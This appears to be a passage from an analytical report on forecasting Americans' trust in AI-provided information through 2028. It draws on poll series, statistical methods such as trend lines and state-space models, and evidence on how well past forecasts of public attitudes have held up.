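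A source's reputation also spreads more easily when everyone reads the same pages. A teacher who has read Wikipedia's article on photosynthesis knows what the students will read, but a chatbot may answer each student differently. People therefore have to rely more on their own experience to judge AI, and they learn little from that experience about the errors they don't notice.

Search engines are a closer match to AI. They don't explain their rankings, they can give different people different results, and the companies that run them change them without consulting users. In Pew's 2012 survey, two-thirds of searchers said it would be a bad thing if a search engine used their past searches to rank their results. About the same share considered search engines fair and unbiased, so trust held steady despite unease about personalised results.

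But a searcher sees a list of pages with the names of their publishers. In the German experiment, people who saw a badly ordered list looked at it for twice as long, and many found the best result at the bottom. A chatbot gives a single answer with no list to examine, although some chatbots provide links. The difference is also disappearing, since search engines now put AI summaries above the links. Pew Research Center found that 20% of American adults consider these summaries extremely or very useful and 52% somewhat useful.

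The web began with far more trust than AI did. In Cole's early figures, only 5% of users thought that little or none of the information online was reliable. In 2023, six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in information from AI. Trust in AI therefore has less room to fall and more room to rise than trust in the web did, so it is risky to predict that it will follow the same path.

People have also taken up AI much faster. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose by roughly 10 points a year between 2024 and 2026, about five times the yearly rise in search engine use after 2002. Daily use grew more slowly, from 6% to 11% of adults in two years, according to AP-NORC. If trust depends on people's experience with a technology, attitudes to AI could change as much in three or four years as attitudes to the web did in fifteen. If it depends more on the general mood about institutions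 and the media, trust in AI will change no faster than trust in the web did. The older cases can't show which is right, because people gained experience with those technologies as the years passed.

### What speeds these cases supply

The table shows how fast answers changed on questions that researchers asked more than once. It omits the accuracy measures because nobody repeated them in a comparable form.

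| Question | Period | Change | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten years or so, or longer** | | | |
| Most or all online information is reliable | 2000–2020 | 55% to 25% | −1.5 |
| Most or all information on sites I visit regularly is reliable | 2007–2016 | 83% to 66% | −1.9 |
| Most or all information from search engines is reliable | 2006–2016 | 64% to 52% | −1.2 |
| Search engines are fair and unbiased | 2004–2012 | 68% to 66% | −0.3 |
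| Most or all information posted by individuals is reliable | 2006–2016 | Between 14% and 17% throughout | About 0 |
| **One or two years** | | | |
| Most or all online information is reliable | 2001–2003 | 58% to 50% | −4 |
| Most or all online information is reliable | 2014–2016 | 43% to 37% | −3 |
| Most or all information from search engines is reliable | One year from 2006 | 62% to 51% | −11 |

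Over about a decade, trust changed by 0 to 2 points a year. Over one or two years, it sometimes changed by 3 or 4 points a year, and once by 11. The short periods in the table are among the fastest in each series, so they are not typical.

Doubt about AI information fell by 7.5 points a year between 2024 and 2026, faster than trust in the web changed in any two-year period in the table. Even the low end of the margin of error, about 4.5 points a year, is slightly faster than any of those changes. Strong confidence in AI information, which is closer to an answer of "most" or "all", rose by only 2 points a year, well within the range for the web. If AI behaves like the older cases, the fall in doubt will slow considerably, because neither the web nor search engines kept up such a pace for a decade.

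These speeds come from fewer independent cases than the table suggests. Four of the five long series are from the same survey, which interviewed many of the same people each year. They also partly measure the same thing, since people use search engines to navigate the web. A general loss of trust in the media would lower several of them at once.

The web, search engines and Wikipedia are familiar examples because they succeeded, so they also cannot show how trust changes when a technology fails. Google's own encyclopedia, Knol, closed in 2012 after about four years, and pollsters have little reason to keep asking about a product that no longer exists. Choosing only successful technologies should favour cases in which trust rose. However, trust rose in only one of these three, where nobody measured it repeatedly, and it fell or stayed flat in the other two.

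Choosing different cases would also give different speeds. Fear of self-driving cars rose by 13 points in a year, and trust in federal agencies' information moved at a similar speed among Republicans and Democrats, in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans’ trust in information from news organizations and social media sites*, Republicans have become more likely since 2024 to trust information from both news organizations and social media. Someone who thinks of AI as a consumer technology like search engines will expect trust to change slowly, while someone who thinks of it as a political institution will expect abrupt change.

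The cases are even weaker evidence about whether trust tends to rise or fall. Only two of the three have a repeated measure of trust, and it did not rise in either. Suppose trust rises for 78% of new information technologies. Two technologies picked at random would then both fail to show a rise about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22). So even if the web and search engines were a random and independent sample, their results could not rule out that trust usually rises.

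## Methods for forecasting a drifting attitude

In AP-NORC polls, 61% of Americans were not very or not at all confident in AI information in October 2023, 64% in August 2024 and 49% in August 2026. If AP-NORC keeps asking the question every two years, the next poll will come in about August 2028. Reasonable ways of extending the three results to that date give forecasts from 34% to 58%.

### Persistence, lines and curves

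A persistence forecast uses the last value as the prediction for the next one, which gives 49%. It involves no trend estimate that could be wrong, and forecasters use it as the benchmark that more elaborate methods have to beat.

A straight line adds a trend. If opinion moves by *b* points a year, the forecast *h* years ahead is

*y*(*t* + *h*) = *y*(*t*) + *b* × *h*

Between the last two polls, doubt fell by 7.5 points a year, so the forecast for two years later is 49 − 15 = 34%. The least-squares line fitted to all three polls, which minimises the sum of the squared misses, falls by 4.9 points a year and reaches about 40%. It is less steep because doubt was lower in 2023 than in 2024. The 2023 question was worded differently, so a forecaster can defend either including or excluding that poll, and the choice changes the forecast by about 6 points.

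Between persistence and a straight line lies the damped trend, in which each year's movement is a fraction *δ* of the previous year's:

*y*(*t* + 2) = *y*(*t*) + *b* × (*δ* + *δ*²)

With *δ* = 0.5, doubt falls by 3.75 points in the first year and 1.9 in the second, which gives a forecast of 43%. Setting *δ* to 0 gives a persistence forecast, and setting it to 1 gives a straight line.

Straight lines eventually produce impossible results. At 7.5 points a year, doubt would reach zero in early 2033 and then turn negative. To prevent this, forecasters draw the line on the logit scale, where a share *p* becomes

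*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The logit of a share is 0 at 50%, rises without limit as the share approaches 100%, and falls without limit as it approaches 0%. Doubt fell from 0.58 on this scale in 2024 to −0.04 in 2026, and another fall of the same size would take it to −0.66, or 34%. The logit line through all three polls gives 40%. Both forecasts match those from straight lines through the percentages, because logits change almost in proportion to percentages near 50%. By early 2033, however, the logit line would put doubt at 11%, while the straight line would put it at zero.

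The choice between a straight line and a logit line matters sooner for small shares. The share who were extremely or very confident rose from 5% to 9%. A straight line gives 13% by 2028 and a logit line gives 16%, because on the logit scale a rise from 5% to 9% is as large as one from 9% to 16%.

### Separating opinion from sampling noise

All of these methods treat a poll as if it were public opinion itself. A state-space model instead separates the true share, which nobody observes, from the share that a poll reports:

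observed share = true share + sampling error

next true share = current true share + drift + random step

The drift is the steady part of the movement, and the random step covers unpredictable changes, such as those caused by news. After each poll, an updating rule called the Kalman filter revises the estimate of the true share.

1. Predict the true share by adding the drift to the last estimate. The variance of this prediction, *V*, is the variance of the last estimate plus that of the random steps since then.
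2. Compute the weight of the new poll, *K* = *V* / (*V* + *s*²), where *s* is the poll's standard error.
3. Move the estimate by *K* times the difference between the poll and the prediction.

A poll therefore moves the estimate more if it is precise or comes after a long gap, when opinion has had time to change. For AP-NORC, *s* is about 2 points, half the margin of error. The drift and the size of the random steps are harder to choose. Suppose there is no drift and the random steps have a standard deviation of 3 points a year. This is a judgment, but it is consistent with trust in the web, where most consecutive yearly readings differed by 3 to 5 points, partly because of sampling error.

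| Poll | Prediction | Observed | Weight on the poll | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | | 61% | | 61% |
| August 2024 | 61% | 64% | 0.73 | 63% |
| August 2026 | 63% | 49% | 0.84 | 51% |

The final estimate is 51% rather than 49% because the rule treats part of the sudden fall as sampling error. Without drift, 51% is also the forecast for 2028, and the 95% interval for the poll's result is 41% to 61%. But these assumptions fit the past badly. Under them, a miss as large as the one in 2026 had a 1-in-200 chance, so either doubt was drifting downwards or the random steps are larger than assumed.

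Estimating the drift from the three polls gives −4.6 points a year, with a margin of error of 4 points. The forecast becomes 40%, with an interval from 27% to 54% that allows for sampling error, random steps and uncertainty about the drift. The margin around 40% is about 14 points, but it would be about 9 if the assumed random steps were 1 point a year and about 20 if they were 5.

### Why three polls can't settle the method

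| Method | Forecast for August 2028 |
|---|---|
| Average of all three polls | 58% |
| State-space model without drift | 51% |
| Persistence | 49% |
| Damped trend, halving each year | 43% |
| Line through all three polls, straight or logit | 40% |
| State-space model with estimated drift | 40% |
| Line through the last two polls, straight or logit | 34% |

Forecasters normally choose between methods by testing them on past data. Here only one such test is possible, which is to forecast the 2026 poll from the two before it. Persistence gives 64%, 15 points too high, and a line through the first two polls gives 72%, 23 points too high. Persistence was closer, but both forecasts were poor, and a single test can't show which method usually does better.

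The polls alone don't provide a useful margin of error either. A line has two adjustable numbers, its height and slope, so it fits any two points perfectly and leaves no errors to measure. Three points leave only one piece of information for estimating the error, and the textbook formula then gives a forecast of 40% plus or minus 136 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The narrower intervals above rely on outside information about sampling error and the usual size of opinion changes.

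A poll in August 2027 would help a little in choosing between the methods. Persistence gives 49% for that date, the line through three polls gives 45%, and the line through two gives about 42%. One poll has a margin of error of 4 points, so it could probably rule out the highest or lowest forecast but not the middle one.

### More frequent polls and pooled polls

Instead of waiting, forecasters can survey people more often. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated survey that asks 11 Americans a day whether they support further development of AI, on a scale from −3 to +3. It produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people between April 2024 and May 2026. The question is about approval, but the same method would work for asking whether AI's answers are true.

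A daily estimate from 11 people has a margin of error of about 1 point on this scale, roughly as much as support changed in the fastest year. If true support took random steps of 0.02 points a day, the updating rule would give each day's answers a weight of only about 4%, so the estimate would effectively average several weeks of answers. Daily data are more useful for dating a change. Jones found that support rose by 0.41 points a year until about April 18, 2025, and then fell by 0.98 points a year, with a standard error of 19 days on the date. Polls in 2024 and 2026 alone would have shown only a modest fall.

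Even with plentiful data, a forecaster can't tell how long a trend will last. Jones extended the recent decline in a straight line and predicted average support of +0.01 in December 2026. From the May 2026 average of 0.46, continuing the rate of decline since April 2025 gives about −0.1 by December, while continuing the average rate over the whole series gives about +0.3. The forecast depends on the starting date used to measure the trend, as it does for AP-NORC's three polls.

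Asking 11 people a day about trust would also make shocks hard to detect. A month's answers would come from about 330 people, so the month-to-month change would have a margin of error of nearly 8 points. A scandal would have to lower trust by about 8 points for the drop to be detectable.

Another way to get frequent estimates is to pool polls that different organisations have already run. Each pollster has a consistent offset, or house effect, caused by its wording, sample and answer options, so the first equation gains a term:

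observed share = true share + house effect + sampling error

The second equation estimates opinion on the days between polls. A pollster has to ask its question at least twice to provide any information about change, because one reading can't separate the house effect from opinion. NORC asked its question about trust in AI information only once, in November 2025, and nobody knows whether that question had a house effect relative to AP-NORC's. If it had none, a line through the 50% who doubted AI information then and the 49% in August 2026 gives a 2028 forecast of 46% instead of 34%.

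### How fast opinions usually move

With so little data on AI, a forecaster can use data on how opinion has changed on other questions. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) covers 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters repeated between 1935 and the 1980s. On 58% of them, opinion never changed by as much as 6 points, the smallest change Page and Shapiro considered distinguishable from sampling error. Of the 556 changes of at least 6 points, 44% were below 10 points and 13% were 20 points or more, usually after many years of gradual movement.

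Quick reversals were also rare. Page and Shapiro found that opinion moved significantly in opposite directions within a few years on only 18% of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to detect such reversals. In 80 questions repeated within weeks or months, the earlier results accounted for 85% of the variation across questions in the later results. This supports persistence over short periods, but it is little evidence about a forecast two years ahead.

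Data from the General Social Survey, which NORC has run since 1972, show how fast attitudes change each year. Smith's *Is There Real Opinion Change?* reports that of 137 attitudes followed for an average of 15 years, 34% did not change significantly. Those with a linear trend moved by an average of 1.1 points a year, and only 6% of them moved faster than 2.5. Doubt about AI information fell at three times that speed.

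These base rates can enter the forecast as a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.4 points a year, which roughly reproduces Smith's speeds. Combining it with the drift estimated from the three AI polls, each weighted by its precision, reduces the drift from −4.6 to about −1.5 points a year. The forecast for 2028 becomes 48%, with an interval from 37% to 59%. If trust in AI behaves like a typical American attitude, it will fall much more slowly than it has recently.

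The AI figure of 15 points in two years may not be typical. Smith also listed the largest changes in the General Social Survey, those of at least 10 points in one year or 15 points in two. Only 36 of about 2,600 intervals (1.4%) had changes that large, and the AI figure would just meet the threshold. Smith attributed 14 of the 36 to events. The largest was a 27-point rise in confidence in the military around the Gulf War of 1991. Another ten came from measurement, mostly because the preceding questions had changed.

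The AI polls may have that problem too. The question just before the one about AI's reliability was the same in 2024 and 2026, but in 2026 AP-NORC added familiar names, such as ChatGPT and Google AI Overviews, to several earlier questions about chatbots and search. Those names may have led respondents to think of better-known products when they judged whether AI information is reliable. If so, a small part of the fall in doubt came from the change in the questionnaire, and doubt actually fell more slowly than the polls suggest.

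### What moves an average over years

An average can move because people change their minds or because the population changes. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, give a general formula for separating the two. For groups with shares *w* and averages *y*, a version that works between two polls is

change in the average = Σ *w̄* × Δ*y* + Σ *ȳ* × Δ*w*

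where the bars mean the midpoint between the two polls. The first sum is the direct change within groups, and the second is the effect of groups growing and shrinking.

Generational replacement is the slowest form of the second effect. Older people die, young people turn 18, and the average changes although nobody has changed their mind. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh proposed a simple way to measure it with repeated polls. The analyst fits an equation to everyone's answers, using the year of the survey and each person's year of birth:

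answer = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × survey year + *b*₂ × birth year

Multiplying *b*₁ by the number of years between the first and last surveys estimates how much people changed their minds. Multiplying *b*₂ by the change in the public's average birth year estimates the effect of replacement.

Public opinion can shift both because younger generations replace older ones and because people change their minds. Downey, in *You Would Choose Now*, analysed a General Social Survey question on whether homeowners should be free to refuse to sell to someone because of race. About 65% agreed in 1973 and less than 20% in 2024. Each generation born between 1900 and 1960 was less likely to agree than the one before, while later generations hardly differed. But people of all generations also changed their minds, so replacement explains only part of the fall. According to research that Smith cites, replacement alone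 moved opinion on 39 other questions by an average of 13 points between 1972 and 1989, or about 0.8 points a year.

Generational replacement is too slow to matter for trust in AI by 2028. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 26% of Gen Z and 15% of Baby Boomers trusted AI information at least most of the time. The two generations are nearly 50 years apart, so trust differs by about 0.23 points per year of birth. The average American adult's birth year moves forward by slightly less than two years every two years, which would raise trust by about 0.4 points. After 20 years the effect would be only about 4 points, assuming today's young adults keep their opinions as they age.

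Events and news change attitudes faster. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey found in *What Moves Public Opinion?* that television news content accounted for a large share of the change in policy opinions from one survey to the next. News commentators and experts had strong effects, while statements by interest groups tended to backfire. A forecaster who can't predict the news in 2028 can only allow for its effects with larger random steps and a wider interval. Smith also found that elections and recessions push some opinions up and down in cycles, but three polls over three years are too few to reveal a cycle in trust in AI.

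### Settled opinions and changing ones

Whether a change in opinion will last also depends on how individuals form their answers. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models. In the active updating model, a person starts from their last answer and adds new influences, so a change persists until something else changes it. In the settled dispositions model, a person has a lasting baseline. News may temporarily push their answer away from that baseline, but their next answer tends to return to it.

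The models make different predictions for someone interviewed three times. Under active updating, the second answer is the best guide to the third. Under settled dispositions, the average of the first two answers is the best guide. Kiley and Vaisey estimated a combination of the two:

third answer = *α* + *β* × (*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer)

If *φ* is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally informative and opinions are settled. A *φ* near 1 means people are updating their opinions. *β* measures how well the earlier answers predict the third.

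They applied this to 183 questions that the General Social Survey had asked the same people three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. For most questions *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 of them they found no evidence of updating. Between the first two interviews, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether a woman pregnant after a rape should be able to have an abortion. If the changes had been temporary, about half of them, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview. The actual number was 147, so only about 18 people seem to have changed their minds for good.

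If trust in AI answers is also settled, the 2026 poll may be a temporary departure, and doubt should return towards its usual level. The average of the three polls, 58%, is a crude estimate of that level and the highest forecast in the table above. But AI resembles the exceptions that Kiley and Vaisey found. People updated more when the thing they were judging had itself changed. For confidence in the leadership of the federal government's executive branch, *φ* was 0.95 when the president changed between interviews and 0.57 when the president stayed the same. AI products in 2026 differ from those in 2023, and people who noticed have a reason to change their answer permanently. People also updated more on gay rights, which was prominent in the news and on which political leaders were changing their positions.

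This method is of limited use for a national forecast. *α* absorbs any shift that affects everyone equally, so the method can't show whether such a shift lasts. It also requires three interviews with the same people, and no panel has been asked about trust in AI answers that often. For now, the reasons to expect the 2026 figure to hold are that the product is changing fast and that quick reversals are rare in Page and Shapiro's data. This case seems stronger than the case for a return to 58%, but nobody has tested either on AI.

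### Why young users don't guarantee rising trust

Americans under 30 use chatbots the most and trust AI information more than older people do, but the replacement calculation shows that overall trust won't rise much within a few years just because they replace older people. Their trust also may not last. On several questions where Kiley and Vaisey found updating, it was concentrated among people aged 30 and under, and on some of these it disappeared after that age. The opinions of today's young adults are therefore probably the easiest to change, in either direction.

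Some evidence suggests that younger people's attitudes toward AI are getting worse. Jones found that support for AI development fell faster among younger people. The yearly change was 0.092 points less negative for each additional ten years of age, so a 25-year-old's support fell by about 0.37 points a year more than a 65-year-old's. Support for AI development can fall while trust in AI's answers rises, but Gen Z's trust in AI information was no higher in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll than a year earlier.

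People can use AI more without relying on it for facts. Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports that in a Gallup poll in May, only 7% of adults relied on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news and information, and 57% didn't use it for news at all. Adults under 50 were only slightly more likely to use it. Someone who mostly asks a chatbot to rewrite emails learns little about how often its facts are right. People who ask it for facts may lose trust if they start out trusting it too much and then catch mistakes.

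### A forecast built from components

A forecaster can estimate each cause of change separately and add the estimates instead of extending a trend line. The result is no more certain, but it shows which assumption matters. The forecast below again starts from 49% doubting AI information in August 2026.

People who start using AI may become less doubtful. AP-NORC also asked how often people get information about the government from an AI chatbot, and the share who never do fell from 69% in 2024 to 51% in 2026. This question is more useful than the one behind the well-known figures for overall chatbot use, because that one changed in 2026. Before then, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), Pew asked it only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Growth in AI use may be slowing. In NORC's polls, the share who never used AI for personal activities fell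 by 9 points between April and August 2025 and by 4 points between August and November.

In Conjointly's survey, trust was 24 points higher among people who had used ChatGPT than among those who had not. If 12% of adults start using AI by August 2028, and half of that difference comes from using AI and half from who chooses to use it, doubt falls by 0.12 × 12, or 1.4 points. If 20% start and the whole difference comes from use, doubt falls by about 5 points. If the whole difference comes from who chooses to use AI, doubt doesn't fall at all.

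**Learning** here means any lasting change in doubt that new users don't account for, whether it comes from experience, better products or AI summaries in search results. New users could account for at most about 4 points of the 15-point fall in doubt between 2024 and 2026, which leaves 11 points, or 5.5 a year. If this rate halves every year, doubt falls by another 2.8 points in the first year and 1.4 in the second, or about 4 in total. If the rate stays the same, doubt falls by 11 points over the two years. If doubt grows by 1.5 points a year, the rate at which trust in the web declined over 20 years, it rises by 3 points.

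**Shocks.** Only a change in the frequency of shocks affects the forecast, because the 2026 figure already includes the usual ones. Suppose there is usually one 8-point shock a year, with a four-month half-life. Doubt would then fall by about 4 points if shocks stopped, and rise by about 4 if they became twice as frequent. The central assumption is that their frequency stays the same.

**Group divergence.** If trust rose in one party and fell by the same amount in the other, the average would not change, because each party, including leaners, makes up 37% of AP-NORC's 2026 sample. If trust moved by 10 points in only one party, the average would move by about 4. The parties have trusted AI information about equally so far, so the central assumption is again no change.

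| Component | Central effect on doubt | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| New users | −1.4 points | −5 to 0 |
| Learning | −4.1 | −11 to +3 |
| Shocks | 0 | −4 to +4 |
| Group divergence | 0 | −4 to +4 |
| Generational replacement | −0.4 | About 0 |
| Sampling error in the 2026 and 2028 polls | 0 | −6 to +6 |
| **Total** | **−6** | **−17 to +5** |

The forecast is therefore 43%, with a range of about 32% to 54% if the components vary independently. The component ranges are judgments rather than calculated intervals, so the total range is also a judgment.

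Learning accounts for about two-thirds of the expected fall and about 40% of the forecast's variance. Without learning, the forecast would be 47%, and with learning at full speed it would be 36%. Knowing exactly how many people will start using AI would hardly narrow the range. A poll that followed the same people as they used AI would therefore improve the forecast more than better predictions of chatbot sales or user numbers.

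The table does not show that the starting point and the learning estimate both use the 2026 poll, so an error in that poll affects both. If the poll understated doubt by 4 points, the true starting point was 53% and the past speed of learning was also lower. The forecast would then be about 49%, a change of nearly 6 points rather than 4. The shock and split components could also be connected, because a scandal at a company linked to one party could cause both.

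### From a trust forecast to a gap forecast

The forecasts above all predict the share of people who choose certain words, not the calibration gap, *g* = *p* − *a*. Forecasting the gap requires converting that share into a percentage of answers that people believe to be correct.

One more assumption allows a rough conversion from the share of people who are not confident in AI to their average estimate of its accuracy. Suppose these estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and people say they are not confident when their estimate is below a fixed threshold. A fall in the doubting share from 64% to 49% then means the average estimate rose by about 8 points. From 49%, a further fall to 43% means a rise of another 3 points, and the range from 32% to 54% means anything from a 9-point rise to a 3-point fall. If people now expect more from AI before they call it reliable,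 the threshold has moved and the conversion is wrong.

Accuracy is at least as hard to predict as trust. Suppose 20% of answers contain a serious error in 2026. In the BBC's repeated test, serious errors fell by around a fifth in six months. If the error rate kept falling by a fifth every six months, it would be about 8% in 2028, and accuracy would have risen by 12 points. But accuracy in use might not rise at all if users brought harder questions as the products improved.

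| Accuracy by 2028 | Perceived accuracy falls 3 points | Rises 3 points | Rises 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | *g* changes by −3 | +3 | +9 |
| Rises 12 points | −15 | −9 | −3 |

Under the central forecast of trust, the gap between trust and accuracy rises by 3 points if accuracy stays the same and drops by 9 points if errors keep falling as they did in the BBC's test. Even a perfect forecast of the poll would therefore not be enough to tell whether the gap will rise or fall.

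Trust and accuracy are not independent, which helps a little. The uncertainty of the gap's change is

Var(Δ*g*) = Var(Δ*p*) + Var(Δ*a*) − 2 × Cov(Δ*p*, Δ*a*)

If people learn from experience, trust rises when accuracy does, so the covariance between them is positive and the gap between trust and accuracy is easier to forecast than their separate uncertainties suggest. If people don't notice errors, the covariance is close to zero.

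A usable forecast needs two series on the same scale. One comes from a survey that asks the "out of 100 answers" question about a named product. The other comes from testing the same product, in the same month, on a sample of the questions people actually ask it. If the product is right about 80% of the time, graders would need to check about 1,500 independent claims per round to measure accuracy to within 2 points. The European Broadcasting Union's journalists rated 2,709 whole answers in a single round, so this is feasible, but someone would have to repeat it every year and pay for the survey as well.

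## How accurate forecasts of public attitudes have been

The 2028 forecast of doubt about AI information depends on judgments about how fast opinion moves. The accuracy of earlier forecasts of public attitudes shows how far to trust such judgments, but few people have published numerical forecasts of attitudes and scored them afterwards. The largest test covers American attitudes in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the tests on attitudes to AI are small.

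### Social scientists against simple methods

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports two tournaments of the Forecasting Collaborative, which was open to social, behavioural and data scientists. In the first, 86 teams each predicted the monthly values of up to 12 measures of American society from May 2020 to April 2021, producing 359 forecasts. In the second, 120 teams produced 546 forecasts for November 2020 to April 2021. Every team received the same data, going back to January 2017.

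Three of the measures were life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion, which the organisers estimated from Twitter posts. Three more were support for Democrats, support for Republicans and political polarization. The other six, which came from volunteers on the website Project Implicit, were explicit and implicit bias towards African Americans and Asian Americans, and explicit and implicit stereotypes about gender and careers.

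To compare measures with different scales, the organisers divided each team's average miss by the average miss of a persistence forecast one month ahead in the historical data. If a measure usually moved half a point a month and a team missed by one point on average, the team scored 2. The teams' average score was above 1 on nine of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on eight in the second.

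This result is less bad than it sounds, because the teams had to forecast up to 12 months ahead. If a measure moves in random steps, even the best possible forecast scores about 2.4 over 12 months and 1.8 over six. The historical data also came from before the pandemic, when several of the measures varied less.

It is fairer to compare the scientists with other people and methods that faced the same task. Grossmann and colleagues gave the first tournament's data to 802 members of the public, and overall the scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than the public's. The scientists were significantly more accurate on four of the twelve measures (life satisfaction, polarization and the two gender stereotypes).

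Grossmann and colleagues also compared the scientists' forecasts with those of three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a straight line, and a random walk, which starts from the last value as a persistence forecast does. The scientists beat all three on only one measure in the first tournament and five in the second. Beating all three is a demanding standard, because nobody knows beforehand which method will do best. The scientists beat the average of the three on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. Overall, the simple methods' errors in the second tournament were about 43% larger than the scientists'. The researchers call the difference small, but an improvement of that size would be useful for forecasting trust in AI.

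Politics was among the hardest subjects to forecast, even though its data came from several reputable national polls. For polarization in the second tournament, a straight-line forecast had about half the error of the scientists' forecasts. Measures that had fluctuated more in the past were also somewhat harder to predict. Doubt about AI information has changed quickly, so it is probably hard to predict too.

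The first tournament also provides some evidence about shocks. The teams' errors were larger for the first six months (an average score of 3.16) than for the next six (2.59), although forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look. Many measures had jumped when the pandemic began and then moved back towards their old values, so teams that had stayed close to the last figures before the jump were more accurate for the second six months than for the first.

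Newer data made forecasts more accurate. Among teams that entered both tournaments, scores for the November to April forecasts improved by about a fifth, from 2.54 for those made in May to 1.99 for those updated in the autumn. The updated forecasts were no more accurate than those of teams that had just joined.

### What the better forecasters did

The more accurate teams started from past data. About half the teams used only theory or intuition, and in the first tournament their forecasts were no better than the public's, while teams that used the data beat the public. Simpler statistical models also did better than complicated ones, and adding outside factors, such as the expected course of the pandemic, didn't significantly improve accuracy.

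Teams were slightly more accurate if a member had published research on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before. But differences in method and experience together explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The measure a team was forecasting explained far more. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was also among the winners of the second.

In Grossmann and colleagues' forecasting tournaments, scientists' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, so a reader comparing two forecasts of trust in AI can't assume that the more confident one is better. The tournaments collected single numbers rather than ranges, so they can't show whether scientists' ranges would have been too narrow.

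Most of the lessons are about a single unusual year, and each measure had at least 39 monthly readings. AP-NORC's question about AI information has three readings in almost three years. Forecasters of that series have far less past data to start from, and starting from past data was the one thing that clearly separated good teams from bad ones.

### Forecasts of a poll nobody had seen

Metaculus is a website that scores users on the accuracy of their forecasts. In *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults answered “Yes”*, 47 users forecast the percentage who would say that robots or AIs could ever be sentient. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs the AIMS survey on AI and morality. The median forecast was 38.6%, with half the forecast distribution between 26.6% and 50.7%, and the survey result was 34.8%.

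Metaculus users also forecast two other results from the same survey. They expected 65.6% for one, and the result was 69.2%. They expected 24.5% for the other, and the result was 57.7%. Two of the three forecasts were within 4 points, and the third missed by 33.

On all of these questions, the forecasters were guessing the first result of a survey they hadn't seen, so they had no earlier value to repeat. Their large miss suggests that forecasts of how the public will answer a new question, such as how many of 100 AI answers are correct, can be far off. It is little evidence of how well people can predict the next result in an existing series.

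### Forecasts of public concern

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) asked AI forecasters what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The polling company Gallup asks Americans about the most important problem every month, and fewer than 0.5% had recently been giving that answer. The median forecast was 2%.

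The result was about 0.6%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the survey. The starting figure was about 0.4%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2 points, while the median forecaster missed by 1.4. The forecasters correctly expected concern to rise, but by about seven times as much as it did.

The same people were good at predicting AI's abilities. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected a top score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The best score when the survey opened was 2%, so a forecast of no change would have been far off. Over a single year, trends were therefore useful for forecasting technical progress but misleading for public concern, which changed too slowly. A forecast of the calibration gap has to account for both rates of change.

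Some of the error probably comes from who took part. The organisers found the 421 respondents mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of this having extremely bad consequences above 10%. People who think about AI this much may overestimate how much others do. Another possible explanation, from Epoch AI, is that many respondents simply picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

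Forecasters still expect a surge in concern despite this result. In Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, 96 forecasters estimated 11.7% for January 2028, about the same share as named immigration in several Gallup polls (8% to 14%). In July 2026, Gallup (2026) still found technology below 0.5%.

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, published a median forecast of 2% for December 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with a 20% chance of a figure below 1% and a 20% chance of one above 7%. July's figure was below the 1% to 7% range, but it could still rise by December. Gallup's rounding also makes forecasts of such small shares hard to score, since 0.4% of 1,000 people is only four people.

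### Forecasts of whether Americans like AI

Most forecasts about AI opinion concern approval rather than trust in its answers, so they are useful here mainly as tests of forecasting.

The same survey of AI forecasters asked a new question for 2026 about Americans' net sentiment on AI, which is the share who think its benefits to society outweigh its drawbacks minus the share who think the opposite. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, copied the question as *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*. The answer will come from the last YouGov poll of 2026 that asks a comparable question. In August 2025, YouGov found 25% on the side of benefits and 36% on the side of drawbacks, a net sentiment of −11 points.

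| Net sentiment in the last YouGov poll of 2026 | Probability in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Below −30 | 11% |
| −30 to −20 | 23% |
| −20 to −10 | 27% |
| −10 to 0 | 25% |
| 0 to +10 | 8% |
| +10 or higher | 7% |

The traders' median was about −14, close to the last reading, with an 80% range from roughly −30 to +5. The range needs to be wide because the rules allow more than one wording. YouGov may ask about benefits and drawbacks, or about whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. In the same month as the −11 result, 32% gave a positive answer to the second question, and 25% said benefits outweighed drawbacks.

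On the second wording, the positive share was 26% in YouGov's January poll, *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), and 31% in a YouGov poll that ended on April 2. These figures show no clear trend. But in a March poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) used different answer options, and 16% expected mostly or entirely positive effects while 47% expected negative ones. The difference, −31 points, falls in the lowest row of the table. If the judge accepted such a poll as comparable, the wording would determine which traders were right.

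The question was still open in early December 2026. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), asked daily from November 5, uses one of the accepted wordings, so its result could settle the question unless a later poll replaces it. A positive result looks unlikely. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

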